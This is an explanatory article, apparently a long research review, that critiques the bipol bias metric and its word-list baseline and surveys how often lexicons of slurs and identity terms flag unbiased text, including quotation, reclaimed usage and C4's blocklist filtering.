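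Bipol's highest score comes from the Dutch version of STSB. Without that dataset, the highest is 0.095. Pagliai and colleagues attribute the Dutch score to the share of texts flagged, 43.5%, and suggest that the nature of the dataset may be responsible. The English original of STSB opens with many video captions about people doing ordinary things, such as a man playing a flute. If the Dutch version keeps that order, many of the flags are probably false positives.

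### Why the gap is so large

Pagliai and colleagues call the baseline "overly confident" because it doesn't exclude unbiased text. But most of the gap follows from the arithmetic, regardless of which texts are biased.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts, 100 of them are prejudiced, and a perfect classifier flags those 100. Suppose the average imbalance ratio is 0.9 in both the prejudiced texts and the rest. Bipol is then 0.09 and the baseline is 0.9. The baseline is ten times as high only because bipol multiplies by the share of texts flagged and the baseline doesn't. The baseline would still be 0.9 if the prejudiced texts were removed.

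A fairer comparison would also multiply the baseline's score by a share, such as the share of texts with at least one listed word. If 40% of the CoLA sentences contained one, the baseline would score 0.4 × 0.958, or 0.38. That is about four times bipol's score of 0.095, whereas the unadjusted score is about ten times as high. Pagliai and colleagues don't report these shares.

The comparison also treats the classifier as the standard. These datasets were built to test grammar, inference, reading and so on, so they have no labels for bias. The only human judgments of bias are on a few examples that Pagliai and colleagues chose and assessed themselves. They consider mT5 right to flag a passage that assumes men are naturally right, and wrong to flag "bill squeezed the puppet through the hole". They also accept a flag on a conversation in which somebody doubts that the death penalty deters murder.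 This may fit their definition of social bias, which covers prejudice about ideas as well as people, but many readers would see an ordinary political opinion.

A classifier that wrongly flags many sentences can still estimate the share of biased sentences better than the baseline does. The baseline's 0.958 on CoLA would be a good estimate of that share only if nearly all of these grammar examples were prejudiced, which is absurd. The score may accurately measure how lopsided the group words are, but that is different from the share of biased sentences.

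### Comparing flagged texts with all texts

The same table allows a better test of the word counts, because bipol's lexicon step covers only the flagged texts, while the baseline covers every text in the dataset. If lopsided word counts were a sign of bias, the flagged texts should score clearly higher than the full dataset.

The flagged texts have a lower ratio than the full set in eight of the ten datasets, including CB (0.875 versus 0.880), CoLA (0.943 versus 0.958), MRPC (0.944 versus 0.957) and QNLI (0.933 versus 0.945). They have a higher ratio in ReCoRD, by 0.023, and in the Dutch sentences, by 0.005. The ratio is therefore almost no help in predicting which texts the classifier will flag.

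This test also relies on the classifier, but results on MAB's two sources support the same conclusion. Alkhaled and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on each source separately. RoBERTa flagged 76% of the test posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 24% of the Jigsaw comments. But the lexicon step gave the flagged posts from the corpus an average score of 0.71, compared with 0.92 for the flagged Jigsaw comments. The other two classifiers, DeBERTa and Electra, showed the same pattern. The offensive jokes in the corpus may often mention two groups to compare them, which would make the counts more even.

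MNLI, Italian SQuAD and the German articles have larger gaps between the two values. In MNLI, the flagged texts average 0.833 and the full set averages 0.965. The numbers in the other two rows can't all come from one formula averaged over every text. No text can score above 1, so an average of 1 for the German articles means that every article scored 1, but the flagged ones average 0.502. In the Italian set, 1.4% of the texts are flagged and average zero, so the overall average should be at most 0.986, but the baseline is 0.989.

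One possible explanation for both rows is that the baseline leaves out texts with no listed words, while bipol's lexicon step counts them as zeros. About half of the flagged German articles would then contain no listed word, and every flagged Italian passage would contain at least one. Pagliai and colleagues don't specify how either method handles texts with no listed words. Even then, the German result is surprising, because it implies that virtually no news article used listed terms for both men and women.

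The meaning of the baseline's score depends heavily on how it treats texts that contain no group words. If it leaves them out, a dataset in which one sentence in 100 contains "he" and the other 99 contain no group words scores 1, the same as a dataset in which every sentence contains "he".

The lexicon step also has little effect on bipol. For eight of the datasets, b_s is between 0.83 and 0.99, so multiplying b_c by it changes the score little. Ranking the datasets by the share of flagged texts gives almost the same order as ranking them by bipol, once the ReCoRD score is corrected. Only the German set moves, from seventh place to ninth.

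The lexicon step mainly adds a tally of matched words, which Alkhaled and colleagues present as an explanation of the score, but the tally can be misleading. Pagliai and colleagues consider mT5 right to flag the CoLA sentence "every senator becomes more corrupt the more lobbyists he talks to" because it overgeneralises about senators. The lexicon has no entry for senators, so the tally records the "he" and the sentence counts as male bias. At least five of the roughly 100 flagged CoLA sentences are about corrupt senators, because CoLA contains many variations on the same sentence.

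This makes one of the study's main conclusions doubtful. Pagliai and colleagues report male bias in many of the datasets and equate it with prejudice against women. But a surplus of "he" in flagged texts is evidence that men come up more often, and the senator sentences add to that surplus even though they aren't about women.

### The check on 200 comments

MAB's labels come from toxicity and offensiveness ratings, so the classifier's validity depends on the assumption that toxic comments are biased. Pagliai and colleagues tested that assumption by asking three people with at least an undergraduate education to label 200 random texts from the English training data. The researchers concluded that toxic comments do contain bias.

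To check the annotators, they mixed in 30 texts on which the original raters had agreed unanimously, and required each annotator to label at least 16 correctly. That is a very low threshold, since someone tossing a coin for each text would pass about 43% of the time.

All three annotators agreed on 51.5% of the texts. Whether this is more than chance would produce depends on how often they chose each label. Annotators labelling at random would all agree on 25% of the texts if they chose the two labels equally often, but on 52% if each of them labelled 80% of the texts biased, or each labelled 80% unbiased.

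The other measure of agreement was a Jaccard similarity of 0.261, which is the overlap between sets divided by their combined size. If the sets are the texts each annotator called biased, all three agreed on only about a quarter of the texts that at least one called biased. Pagliai and colleagues caution against reading this figure like kappa, a common agreement score that corrects for chance. It still suggests the annotators often disagreed about what counts as bias.

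The exercise can support the claim that some toxic comments are biased, which few people would dispute. Training a classifier on MAB requires the stronger claim that most texts rated 0.1 or higher are biased and most texts rated lower are not. To test this, the researchers would need to compare the annotators' labels with MAB's labels, text by text. Two hundred texts would be rather few for that, because the margin of error for a share of all 200 is 7 percentage points. If the sample matches the training data, only about 61 of the texts are labeled "biased", and the margin for a share of those is nearly 13 points.

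### Other studies with bipol

Adewumi and colleagues had already used bipol on five English datasets from SuperGLUE, without a lexicon baseline. Their three classifiers, trained on MAB, gave scores between 0.005 and 0.076, and CB scored highest with all three. Scores differed little between classifiers. Those for CB were 0.068, 0.076 and 0.074, close to the 0.084 that Pagliai and colleagues later got with mT5. So bipol's low scores don't depend much on the choice of model. But all these classifiers learned from the same labels, so they would share any errors that come from treating toxicity as bias.

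Independent tests of bipol are hard to find. Alkhaled and colleagues' project page lists three papers, all from their own group. It also lists reducing false positives as future work.

More recently, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, separate the two quantities that bipol multiplies. They treat unequal representation as a property of a whole dataset, measured with word lists for each group, and explicit stereotypes as a property of individual sentences, detected in a separate step. They filter out stereotypes, but correct unequal representation by adding versions of sentences with the group words swapped, such as "she" for "he".

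A developer can't tell from a single bipol score which remedy a dataset needs. A score of 0.09 could mean that the classifier flagged 10% of the texts and their group words were very lopsided, or that it flagged 90% and the group words were almost balanced.

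## Why do these scores come out high on neutral text?

An unprejudiced collection of texts with equal numbers of male and female words can easily score 0.85 or more on the lexicon baseline. Most of this comes from how the score is calculated. Short texts contain few listed words, and a ratio calculated from one or two words is usually extreme. Leaving out texts with no listed words keeps the average high. Badly chosen list entries also add matches in sentences that aren't about any group.

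### One word gives the maximum score

"He parked the car" contains one male term and no female terms, so its imbalance ratio is |1 − 0| / 1 = 1. Any text with exactly one gendered word gets this score, the highest possible on the gender axis, whatever its other words are, because the difference between the male and female counts equals their total.

Alkhaled and colleagues point out that one "he" and no "she" gives the same score as 1,000 "he" and no "she". They give this as the reason bipol reports a tally of words along with the score, but it is also a problem for the score itself. A text with 1,000 male pronouns and no female ones is clearly about men, but we can learn almost nothing from a single male pronoun about how a writer treats men and women.

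### A balanced collection that scores 0.85

Suppose every listed word in a collection is equally likely to be male or female, regardless of the words around it. Of the sentences with at least one listed word, 70% have one, 20% have two and 10% have three.

- With one word, the ratio is always 1.
- With two words, the ratio is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the expected ratio is 0.5.
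- With three words, all three match a quarter of the time, for a ratio of 1. Otherwise the split is two to one, for a ratio of 1/3. The expected ratio is (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5.

The expected average for the collection is therefore

(0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.85

This score is higher than the 0.829 that Pagliai and colleagues report for ReCoRD, although the imaginary collection doesn't favour either gender. The score is high because the formula takes an absolute value, so a sentence with an extra "he" and a sentence with an extra "she" both add to the average when they should offset each other.

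The effect shrinks slowly as texts get longer.

| Listed words in the text | Expected ratio if male and female words are equally likely |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

A text needs about 64 listed words before its expected ratio falls below 0.1.

Real sentences score higher than this because their gendered words usually refer to the same person. "She lost her keys" has two female terms for one woman. If each further word has an 80% chance of matching the first, the expected ratio is 0.8 for two words and 0.76 for three, and the average for the collection rises to 0.94. Eight of the ten baseline scores that Pagliai and colleagues report are between 0.94 and 1, so a balanced collection of ordinary sentences could score about the same.

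A real imbalance hardly affects the average. If the words in the first example were independent but 80% of them were male, the average would rise only from 0.85 to 0.90, which is less than the increase from repeating "she" and "her" for the same woman.

### Pooling the counts

The obvious alternative is to add up all the counts before dividing. In the balanced collection, 1,000 sentences with a match contain 700 + 400 + 300 = 1,400 listed words, of which about 700 are male and 700 female. The pooled ratio is

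|700 − 700| / 1,400 = 0

In the balanced collection, the male and female word counts would typically differ by about 30 by chance, giving a pooled ratio of 0.02. If 80% of the words were male, the counts would be 1,120 and 280, and the pooled ratio would be 0.6. Pooling therefore separates the two collections by about 0.6, while averaging separates them by 0.05.

The published tallies allow a similar comparison on real text. Alkhaled and colleagues' lists match about 10,300 male and 5,560 female terms in the comments that the DeBERTa classifier flagged in bipol's own test data. Pooling these matches gives a ratio of 0.30, compared with a reported average of 0.92. Adewumi and colleagues' tally for BoolQ, a set of passages for answering yes-or-no questions, has 158 male and 68 female matches. The pooled ratio is 0.40 and the reported average is 0.80. The averages also cover race and religion,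 so the comparison isn't exact, but the differences are in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

The test data have about 15,900 gendered words and 24,400 flagged comments, so many of the ratios must come from one or two words. In BoolQ, the roughly 52 flagged passages have more than four gendered words each. If each word were independently and equally likely to be male or female, the gender ratios would average about 0.4. The reported average is much higher, probably because each passage is about one person.

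Pooling also has weaknesses, because one long biography can outweigh hundreds of short comments, and 500 stories about only men and 500 equally long stories about only women get a combined score of zero. A developer can use the pooled score to check whether a collection mentions women as often as men, but not whether individual stories include both.

### Texts with no listed words

Most sentences don't mention any group. The published formula doesn't specify how to treat them, but the published results give some strong hints.

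The clearest evidence comes from WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing whether programs can work out which person a pronoun refers to. Alkhaled and colleagues note that its bias is limited to gender, so no WinoBias sentence could score above 1/3 if the program counted race and religion as zeros. But the lexicon step averages 0.98, 0.94 and 1 on the sentences that their three classifiers flagged. The program must therefore leave out axes with no matches, as the average of 0.92 on bipol's own test data also suggests.

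The lexicon program probably leaves whole texts with no matches out of the average too. DeBERTa flagged 3.5% of the 400 sentences from COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and the lexicon step gave those 14 sentences an average of 1. One of them, "the terrorist set off the bomb", doesn't seem to contain a listed word. If the program had counted it as a zero, the average could have been at most 13/14, or 0.93.

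This is an inference from the results. The rule may have been different in Pagliai and colleagues' later study, where no single rule fits all the German scores.

Suppose only 200 texts in a collection of 1,000 contain listed words, and those 200 average 0.85. Leaving out the other 800 gives a score of 0.85, and counting them as zeros gives 0.17. The lower score mostly reflects how often the texts mention people, though it looks more sensible. It would also change if the same articles were split into sentences, because a larger share of the pieces would have no matches.

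With unmatched texts left out, the score roughly measures whether a text that mentions a group mentions only that group. Most short sentences that mention a group mention only one, because most are about one person.

### Words that don't belong on the list

The calculations so far assume that every match refers to a group. The stray entries on bipol's female list, "old", "love", "favorite" and "significant", account for 1,185 of the roughly 5,560 female matches in the test data, or 21%. The male list includes "cat", "joe", "buck" and "jack", but these make up only about 1% of male matches. They can matter more in a small dataset. In the BoolQ tally, "jack", which is usually a man's name, has eight matches and "man" has one.

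The other lists have similar problems. "Charlie" is on the list for white people, and "Ann" is on the lists for both black and white people. Many entries on the religious lists look like glossary terms. One entry on the Muslim list is "AH", the abbreviation for years in the Islamic calendar. Pagliai and colleagues convert their texts to lower case, so if the program also converts the lists, it will find a Muslim term in "ah, I see".

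Every entry added to a word list is another chance for an accidental match, and one accidental match gives an otherwise neutral sentence a score of 1. A longer list doesn't necessarily produce more matches, however. "He", "him", "she" and "her" account for 69% of the gender matches in the test data, while dozens of other entries have none.

Alkhaled and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "love" and "old" are subjective. They reply, and repeat on their project page, that users can remove these words or cancel them out by putting them in both the male and female lists. These two remedies have different effects.

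| Sentence | "Old" on the female list | "Old" removed | "Old" on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old bridge is closed. | 1 | no score | 0 |
| He sold the old car. | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| She sold the old car. | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Removing "old" from its list is clearly right for the sentence about the bridge, which isn't about anybody's gender. But it raises the score of "He sold the old car" from 0 to 1, because "old" had been offsetting "he". Putting "old" on both lists cancels it in the numerator but counts it twice in the denominator, which reduces the weight of the other words. Adding "the" to both lists would likewise lower most scores without changing any of the texts.

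The pooled test data show the same effect on a larger scale. Removing the four female words raises the ratio from 0.30 to 0.40, and putting them on both lists raises it to 0.35, because the misplaced words had been offsetting part of the male surplus. Adding "his", which is missing from the published male terms, would raise the ratio further. If "his" were half as common as "he", the ratio would be about 0.51 with the four words removed. Correcting the list makes the count a better measure of representation, but here it also raises the score.

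### Assumptions that come with the list

Some entries reflect a view of the group rather than a simple mistake. Bipol's female list includes "wife", "spouse", "partner", "housewife" and "homemaker", but the male terms in the published tallies don't include "husband". "The husband and wife signed the lease" therefore has one female match and no male matches, and scores 1. "Tomboyish" and "amazonian", which usually describe women, are on the male list. These associations came with the thesaurus entries and were probably unintended.

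Antoniak and Mimno found this kind of problem in many of the 178 lists they gathered. One list of "ugliness" words includes "fat" and "wrinkled", so a study using it would build prejudice about weight and age into its definition of ugliness. A list of "unpleasant" words includes "cancer", which may be more common in texts about some groups for reasons unrelated to prejudice. They also argue that lists turn people's lives into crude categories when they use names to stand for race or reduce gender to two opposites.

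One test measured whether pairs of word lists can tell two groups apart. It used a word embedding to rank the whole vocabulary along the line between the two lists, then measured how far apart the lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists of female and male family words, such as "sister" and "brother", scored 0.91. Another pair of female and male lists, with words such as "countrywoman" and "witches" in one and "countryman" and "wizards" in the other, scored only 0.38. Two lists of black and white surnames scored 0.05, which is unsurprising because both include "Harris" and "Robinson".

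These scores come from embeddings, so they don't show how much a simple count would change. But the surname example also applies to counts. Every "Harris" would add one match to each side, so a text with no other listed names would look perfectly balanced.

van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, tried to reproduce the study. The original code wasn't public, so they rewrote it from the description and a long email exchange with Antoniak. They trained 20 models on resampled versions of each of four text collections. Their vocabulary sizes didn't match the original and a few results differed slightly, but most of the findings held up. Different published lists of female words again gave very different results when used to measure closeness to unpleasant words. This is good evidence that the original calculations were sound, but it doesn't extend the finding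 much because they used the same lists and texts.

Weighting the words in a lexicon is unlikely to make up for a poor choice of words. *MABPD* (2026) tests this in a system that detects media bias through debates between AI agents. Its lexicon gives each term a bias score, and the program picks the highest-scoring match in each sentence as evidence. The test used 1,173 records from BABE, a labelled dataset of media bias, that contained at least one listed term. Reducing the 19 different score values to four left 96.7% of the selected evidence unchanged, and removing the scores altogether left 90.7% unchanged. The scores probably made so little difference because, when a sentence has only one match, the program picks that word whatever its score, so the choice of words on the list would matter much more.

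Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers trace where a list came from, examine its words, publish it in full with the reasons for it, and compare it with alternative lists. The bipol papers cite their study and publish many of the terms, but they report scores for only one set of lists per language. Rerunning the baseline with "husband" and "his" added and "old" removed would take little work and would show how much a score depends on a few entries.

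### What better arithmetic can fix

Pooling fixes the inflated score for balanced collections. Another fix is to average the signed imbalance of each text, counting male surpluses as positive and female ones as negative, and take the absolute value only afterward. This second method gives every text equal weight, so a long biography can't dominate the average. It works less well for religion, where there are three groups and no obvious positive or negative direction.

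Requiring a minimum number of listed words helps if texts are long enough. A minimum of ten would lower the expected score of a balanced text to about 0.25, but it would exclude every sentence in the 0.85 example and nearly every sentence in a dataset such as CoLA. Researchers would have to pool sentences into longer documents first.

Confidence intervals show how uncertain a score is when it is based on only a few words. With one male word and no female words, a standard 95% interval for the underlying share of male words runs from 2.5% to 100%. With 1,400 independent words split evenly, the interval for the imbalance extends about 0.05 either way. Real words aren't independent, because an author who writes "she" will probably write it again, so it is better to resample whole texts and recalculate the score each time.

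An interval around the original average would be misleading, though, because having many sentences would make it narrow even though the average is a poor measure of imbalance. For 1,000 sentences from the balanced collection, it would run from about 0.83 to 0.87.

None of these fixes gives the program information about what a sentence claims, so a collection that insults men and women equally often could still have a pooled ratio of 0. Pooling also can't help a moderator judge a single comment. The comment may contain only one listed word, which could be part of a quotation or have an unrelated meaning, and there is nothing to pool it with.

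## Which unbiased sentences does a word list flag?

A matched word indicated prejudice about 5% of the time in one large labelled sample and about 52% of the time in another. The researchers searched for different words and asked annotators to look for different things, which probably explains most of the gap. The harmless matches in both samples have a fairly small number of causes, and researchers have measured how often a few of them occur.

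### How often a match is hateful

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, found 33,458 users who had written at least one, and collected those users' 85.4 million tweets. They then randomly sampled about 25,000 of these tweets that contained a listed term. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

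A majority of workers labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, 76% offensive, and 16.6% neither. Workers unanimously labeled 1.3% hate speech. Every tweet in the sample matched the list, so the list's precision in detecting hate speech is 5%. The study gives no false-positive rate because the sample excludes the harmless tweets that the list didn't match.

The precision is so low partly because the list is broad. Hatebase collects terms that internet users have identified as hateful, and it includes "bird" and "charlie", which people rarely use hatefully. The definition of hate speech was also strict. A tweet counted only if it expressed hatred towards a group or aimed to insult, humiliate or derogate its members, and Davidson and colleagues told workers that an offensive word didn't by itself make a tweet hate speech. They mention a comparable Twitter study that found 11.6%, and attribute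 the difference to their own stricter criteria.

The 5% figure underestimates precision for social bias, because the workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, and many of the sexist tweets would count as prejudice against women. If every offensive tweet counted as biased, precision would be 81%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and these labels are not enough to narrow that range. The clearest false positives are the 16.6% of flagged tweets that workers found neither hateful nor offensive.

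Some of the labels are also wrong. In one tweet, someone asked why nobody was boycotting the racist team name "Redskins", and workers labelled the tweet as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspect that people skimmed such tweets and picked out the hateful-looking words, which would produce the same errors as a word list.

Shortening the list reduces the number of unbiased sentences it flags. In *Hate Lingo*, ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) started with 740 English terms from Hatebase and removed, over five passes, those that brought in harmless tweets or depended heavily on context. "Pancake", for example, has harmless uses. The remaining terms still matched tweets by people denouncing slurs, such as one that criticised another user for saying the n-word and expecting an apology to fix it.

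ElSherief and colleagues then kept only tweets that scored high on automatic measures of both toxicity and personal attack, mentioned another account, and contained a word such as "you". Workers judged 97.8% of a sample of the resulting tweets about individuals to be hate speech. This is a large improvement on 5%, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the shorter list from that of the extra filters.

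Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths give a better breakdown of the harmless matches in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*. They collected Reddit comments that all contain a slur and sorted them by how the writer uses it. They give the counts in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022).

| How the comment uses the slur | Comments | Share |
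|---|---|---|
| To derogate somebody | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Neither to derogate nor to reclaim the word | 16,729 | 42.0% |
| In an unrelated sense | 1,998 | 5.0% |
| As a reclaimed word | 553 | 1.4% |

A list of these slurs would have a precision of about 52% on this corpus, ten times the precision Davidson and colleagues found. Slurs are stronger evidence of hostility than "bird" is, and a comment can be derogatory without being hate speech. But the shares aren't estimates for Reddit as a whole, because the researchers chose comments from hostile, supportive and general communities.

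### Neutral mentions of a group

Word lists work better for slurs than for identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", which appear in both biased and unbiased writing about a group. One tweet in Davidson and colleagues' sample, from a gay man, praises an actor and welcomes the casting of an openly queer man in a leading role. Both "gay" and "queer" can be insults, but here they are part of a compliment.

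Kurrek and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where 58% of comments containing "gay" are labeled toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. A program that flagged every comment containing "gay" would do much better than random flagging on these pages, but 42% of its flags would be wrong. The word is probably a weaker signal elsewhere, because vandals on discussion pages use it as an insult more often than journalists do in news articles.

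Udagawa and colleagues sampled more than three million English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran their regard classifier on the sentences about each group. Among seven racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, at just over 20%. As a rough estimate for general web text, then, most sentences that mention members of each group aren't negative about them.

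A sentence can portray someone negatively without being prejudiced. One negative example reports that a female doctor pleaded no contest to setting a fire, but it doesn't generalise about any group. A positive example, by contrast, makes a flattering generalisation about Japanese people's manners and politeness. The 20% figure is therefore only a rough limit on how many sentences are biased, but a list of identity terms would almost certainly be wrong far more often than right on text like this.

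Scores based on how often words appear near a group's name have the same problem. They typically pick out topical words, such as "palestinian" for "arab". The top words include "xi" and "beijing" for "chinese", "bush", "coalition" and "troops" for "iraqi", and "diego", "angeles" and "vegas" for "mexican". These words reflect where people live, who governs them and which wars were in the news.

The 50 most frequent words included less than 4% of the stereotypes on the SeeGULL list. Most words near the top of a plain frequency ranking reflect the text's subject matter rather than stereotypes.

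### Words with another meaning

A word list also often flags sentences in which the matched word doesn't refer to a social group. The identity list that Udagawa and colleagues used has 97 keywords in ten classes, including nationality, religion, disability and economic status, and many of the keywords are everyday adjectives. "Poor" matches a sentence about a film with poor reviews, "vegan" matches one about a nail polish, and "female" matches one about fireflies.

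To remove such matches, they wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person who is autistic". Given a sentence, the keyword and its definition, a model predicts whether the keyword refers to such a person. To create training data, they used Mixtral-8x22B, a large open language model, to label 1,000 web sentences per keyword. They then trained a much smaller model on those labels so that it could process millions of sentences with less compute.

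The small model agreed with Mixtral only moderately, with an average kappa of about 0.59. Human annotators didn't agree with each other much better, so part of the disagreement probably comes from sentences that are hard to classify. For example, "rural" in "rural roads" describes roads, but an article about rural roads may be mainly about the people who live there. Udagawa and colleagues don't report what share of keyword matches the model rejected, so we can't tell from the study how often the plain list was wrong.

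The rate for slurs in the Reddit corpus is 5%. Kurrek and colleagues' example is a slur for transgender people that car owners also use as short for "transmission". A comment in a Honda forum complains that one is "dying on me". Readers who know the forum will understand the comment, but a program that checks only for the matched word can't distinguish the two meanings.

A word list probably flags unbiased sentences much more often when its terms are slang made from common words. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) describes a search of 185,795 Urban Dictionary entries for 118 terms from queer slang, which produced 3,184 sentences. Even in a dictionary of slang, where slang senses should be unusually common, terms such as "bear", "tea" and "drag" usually had their ordinary meanings, so the researchers had to check every sentence by hand.

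Changing the list can't solve the problem if a word has both a hateful and a harmless meaning. *HALTT* (2026) introduces a hate lexicon that records neutral and derogatory senses of the same word. This helps identify risky entries, since a word with several neutral senses will presumably cause more false positives than a word with none. But a person or model still has to decide which sense a writer intended.

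Names cause the same problem. If a list of religious terms includes "Christian", it flags a sentence in Udagawa and colleagues' data that is about a photographer whose first name is Christian. Skipping capitalised words wouldn't help, because English also capitalises "Christian" and "Asian" when they refer to groups. None of these studies measured what share of matches are names. That share must depend heavily on the type of text, since a sports report contains far more names than a recipe.

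### Quotation, reporting and replies

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase to make a claim, while someone who quotes it and replies that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes mentions it to reject it.

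Gligorić and colleagues collected 1,826 pairs of hateful or false statements and replies to them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. This overlap is a serious problem for any list, including a list of phrases. "Born greedy" is a more specific entry than "Jews" and would avoid most neutral mentions of Jewish people, but it would still match a reply that repeats the phrase. A more specific entry may make this error relatively more common, because the people most likely to repeat a distinctive hateful phrase are those who believe it and those who are arguing against it.

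Ignoring text inside quotation marks would only partly fix the problem, because online replies often leave the marks out. The percentages that Gligorić and colleagues report for replies to hate speech are consistent with a test set of 90 replies, only seven of which contained quotation marks. A program that skipped quoted text would still process the other 83 in full. It would also miss hateful posts whose writers put a slur in quotation marks for effect.

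Gligorić and colleagues found that trained classifiers and language models flagged some of the replies in their pairs as hateful. They didn't test a word list, but one that contained the shared words would flag every reply, so its false-positive rate on this set could reach 100%.

The 42% of comments in the Reddit corpus that neither derogate nor reclaim presumably include many mentions. Kurrek and colleagues point out that victims of abuse often discuss slurs or repeat them when describing what happened, and that people who call out sexism may repeat the sexist message. But the category is broader than mention, so 42% is at best a rough upper limit on the share of mentions in the corpus.

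Journalism contains mentions too. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, print examples from a standard collection of news text that contain words from common blocklists, the word lists developers use to reject text. In one, a man "reportedly called her a 'terrorist'" when they first met. In another, a woman has told the writer that Russians hate Jews. Her claim may itself be a prejudiced generalisation about Russians, so a flag could be right for a reason unrelated to the listed word "jews".

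### Reclaimed words

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with affection or pride, and recent research suggests that this is common in some vocabularies. *SLAyiNG* (2025) presents a dataset of queer slang, including terms because people within the community use them. The sources of these terms label about 15% of them as slurs, derogatory or potentially offensive.

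In the Reddit corpus, the share of reclaimed uses is only 1.4%. This may be an underestimate, because labelling a use as reclaimed requires some evidence that the writer belongs to the group, and short comments often contain none.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge 300 posts, 100 each with the n-word, the b-word and a slur for gay men. Each person annotated posts with a slur that their own community has reclaimed. The annotators called the use derogatory in 58.5% of the labels. A word list containing these slurs would flag every post, so by the annotators' judgment it would be wrong about two times in five. This proportion doesn't describe social media in general, because the researchers deliberately chose both posts that an automatic tool rated highly toxic and posts it rated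 harmless.

The annotators also agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, as kappa does, averaged 0.21 across all the questions for the b-word, 0.15 for the slur for gay men and 0.06 for the n-word. Agreement on whether a use was derogatory was somewhat higher, between 0.19 and 0.33, but far below the 0.8 that researchers usually consider high.

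Two people gave opposite labels to a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One recognised a reference to Beyoncé, and the other found the post meaningless. Words with more than one meaning also made labelling harder. In some posts, the b-word meant a female dog or "complain", and the slur for gay men was British or Australian slang for a cigarette. Annotators left 11.7% of the required b-word questions blank, compared with 0.6% for the n-word, partly because of such posts.

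The annotators also judged whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, once imagining that the author belonged to the targeted group and once imagining that the author didn't. For the n-word and the slur for gay men, they tended to want fewer posts reported when they imagined an author from the group. Because the text was the same both times, no word list or other method that uses only the text can match both sets of answers without knowing who wrote the post.

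The study had only six to nine annotators per slur, all recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. But if well-informed members of a group can't agree on whether a post is derogatory, there is no single correct answer to whether flagging it is a false positive, and any measured error rate depends on whom the researchers asked.

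### What C4's word list removed

Flagging a harmless sentence has limited consequences if a person reviews the flag, but usually nobody does this when developers use a list to choose training text. C4's developers rejected web pages that contained words from a public list, originally compiled to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list includes the word "sex" as well as slurs.

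Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this filter. Filtering reduced the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, as one would expect from a rule that rejects a page for a single match.

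Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and caring for infants. It is hard to write a page on cervical screening or a court ruling on assault without using the listed words.

Some clusters in the remaining 69% consisted of hate speech, and individual pages may not match their cluster's main topic. So the study shows that most of the removed text wasn't mainly pornography, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate for the filter.

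A word list can also flag research papers more often than web pages, though few people would call the papers more toxic. One lexicon of toxic terms matches 17% of the documents in peS2o, a collection of research papers. That is a higher share than in any of nine other large corpora, including several made from web pages. A trained classifier flags only 9.6% of the same papers. The lexicon matches so many papers partly because they are long, and a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. The median paper has about 4,600 tokens, while the median page in C4, a web corpus, has 227.

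### Which groups lost the most text

Dodge and colleagues also checked whether the filter affected some groups more than others. They searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association, ahead of racial and ethnic terms.

They then read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. If they read 50 pages for each word, the margins of error are about 11 and 13 percentage points. The filter was therefore right about most of the removed pages, but in a collection this large, even a fifth of the removed pages mentioning lesbians could be a lot of ordinary writing about lesbian life.

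The differences between dialects are larger. Dodge and colleagues used a model that estimates which variety of English a document is written in.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

African American English made up only 0.07% of the pages in C4 after filtering. Reclaimed words are one likely reason the share is so low, since the list contains the spelling of the n-word that many Black Americans use with one another. Davidson and colleagues found the same spelling in everyday tweets, some of which their annotators labelled offensive rather than hateful.

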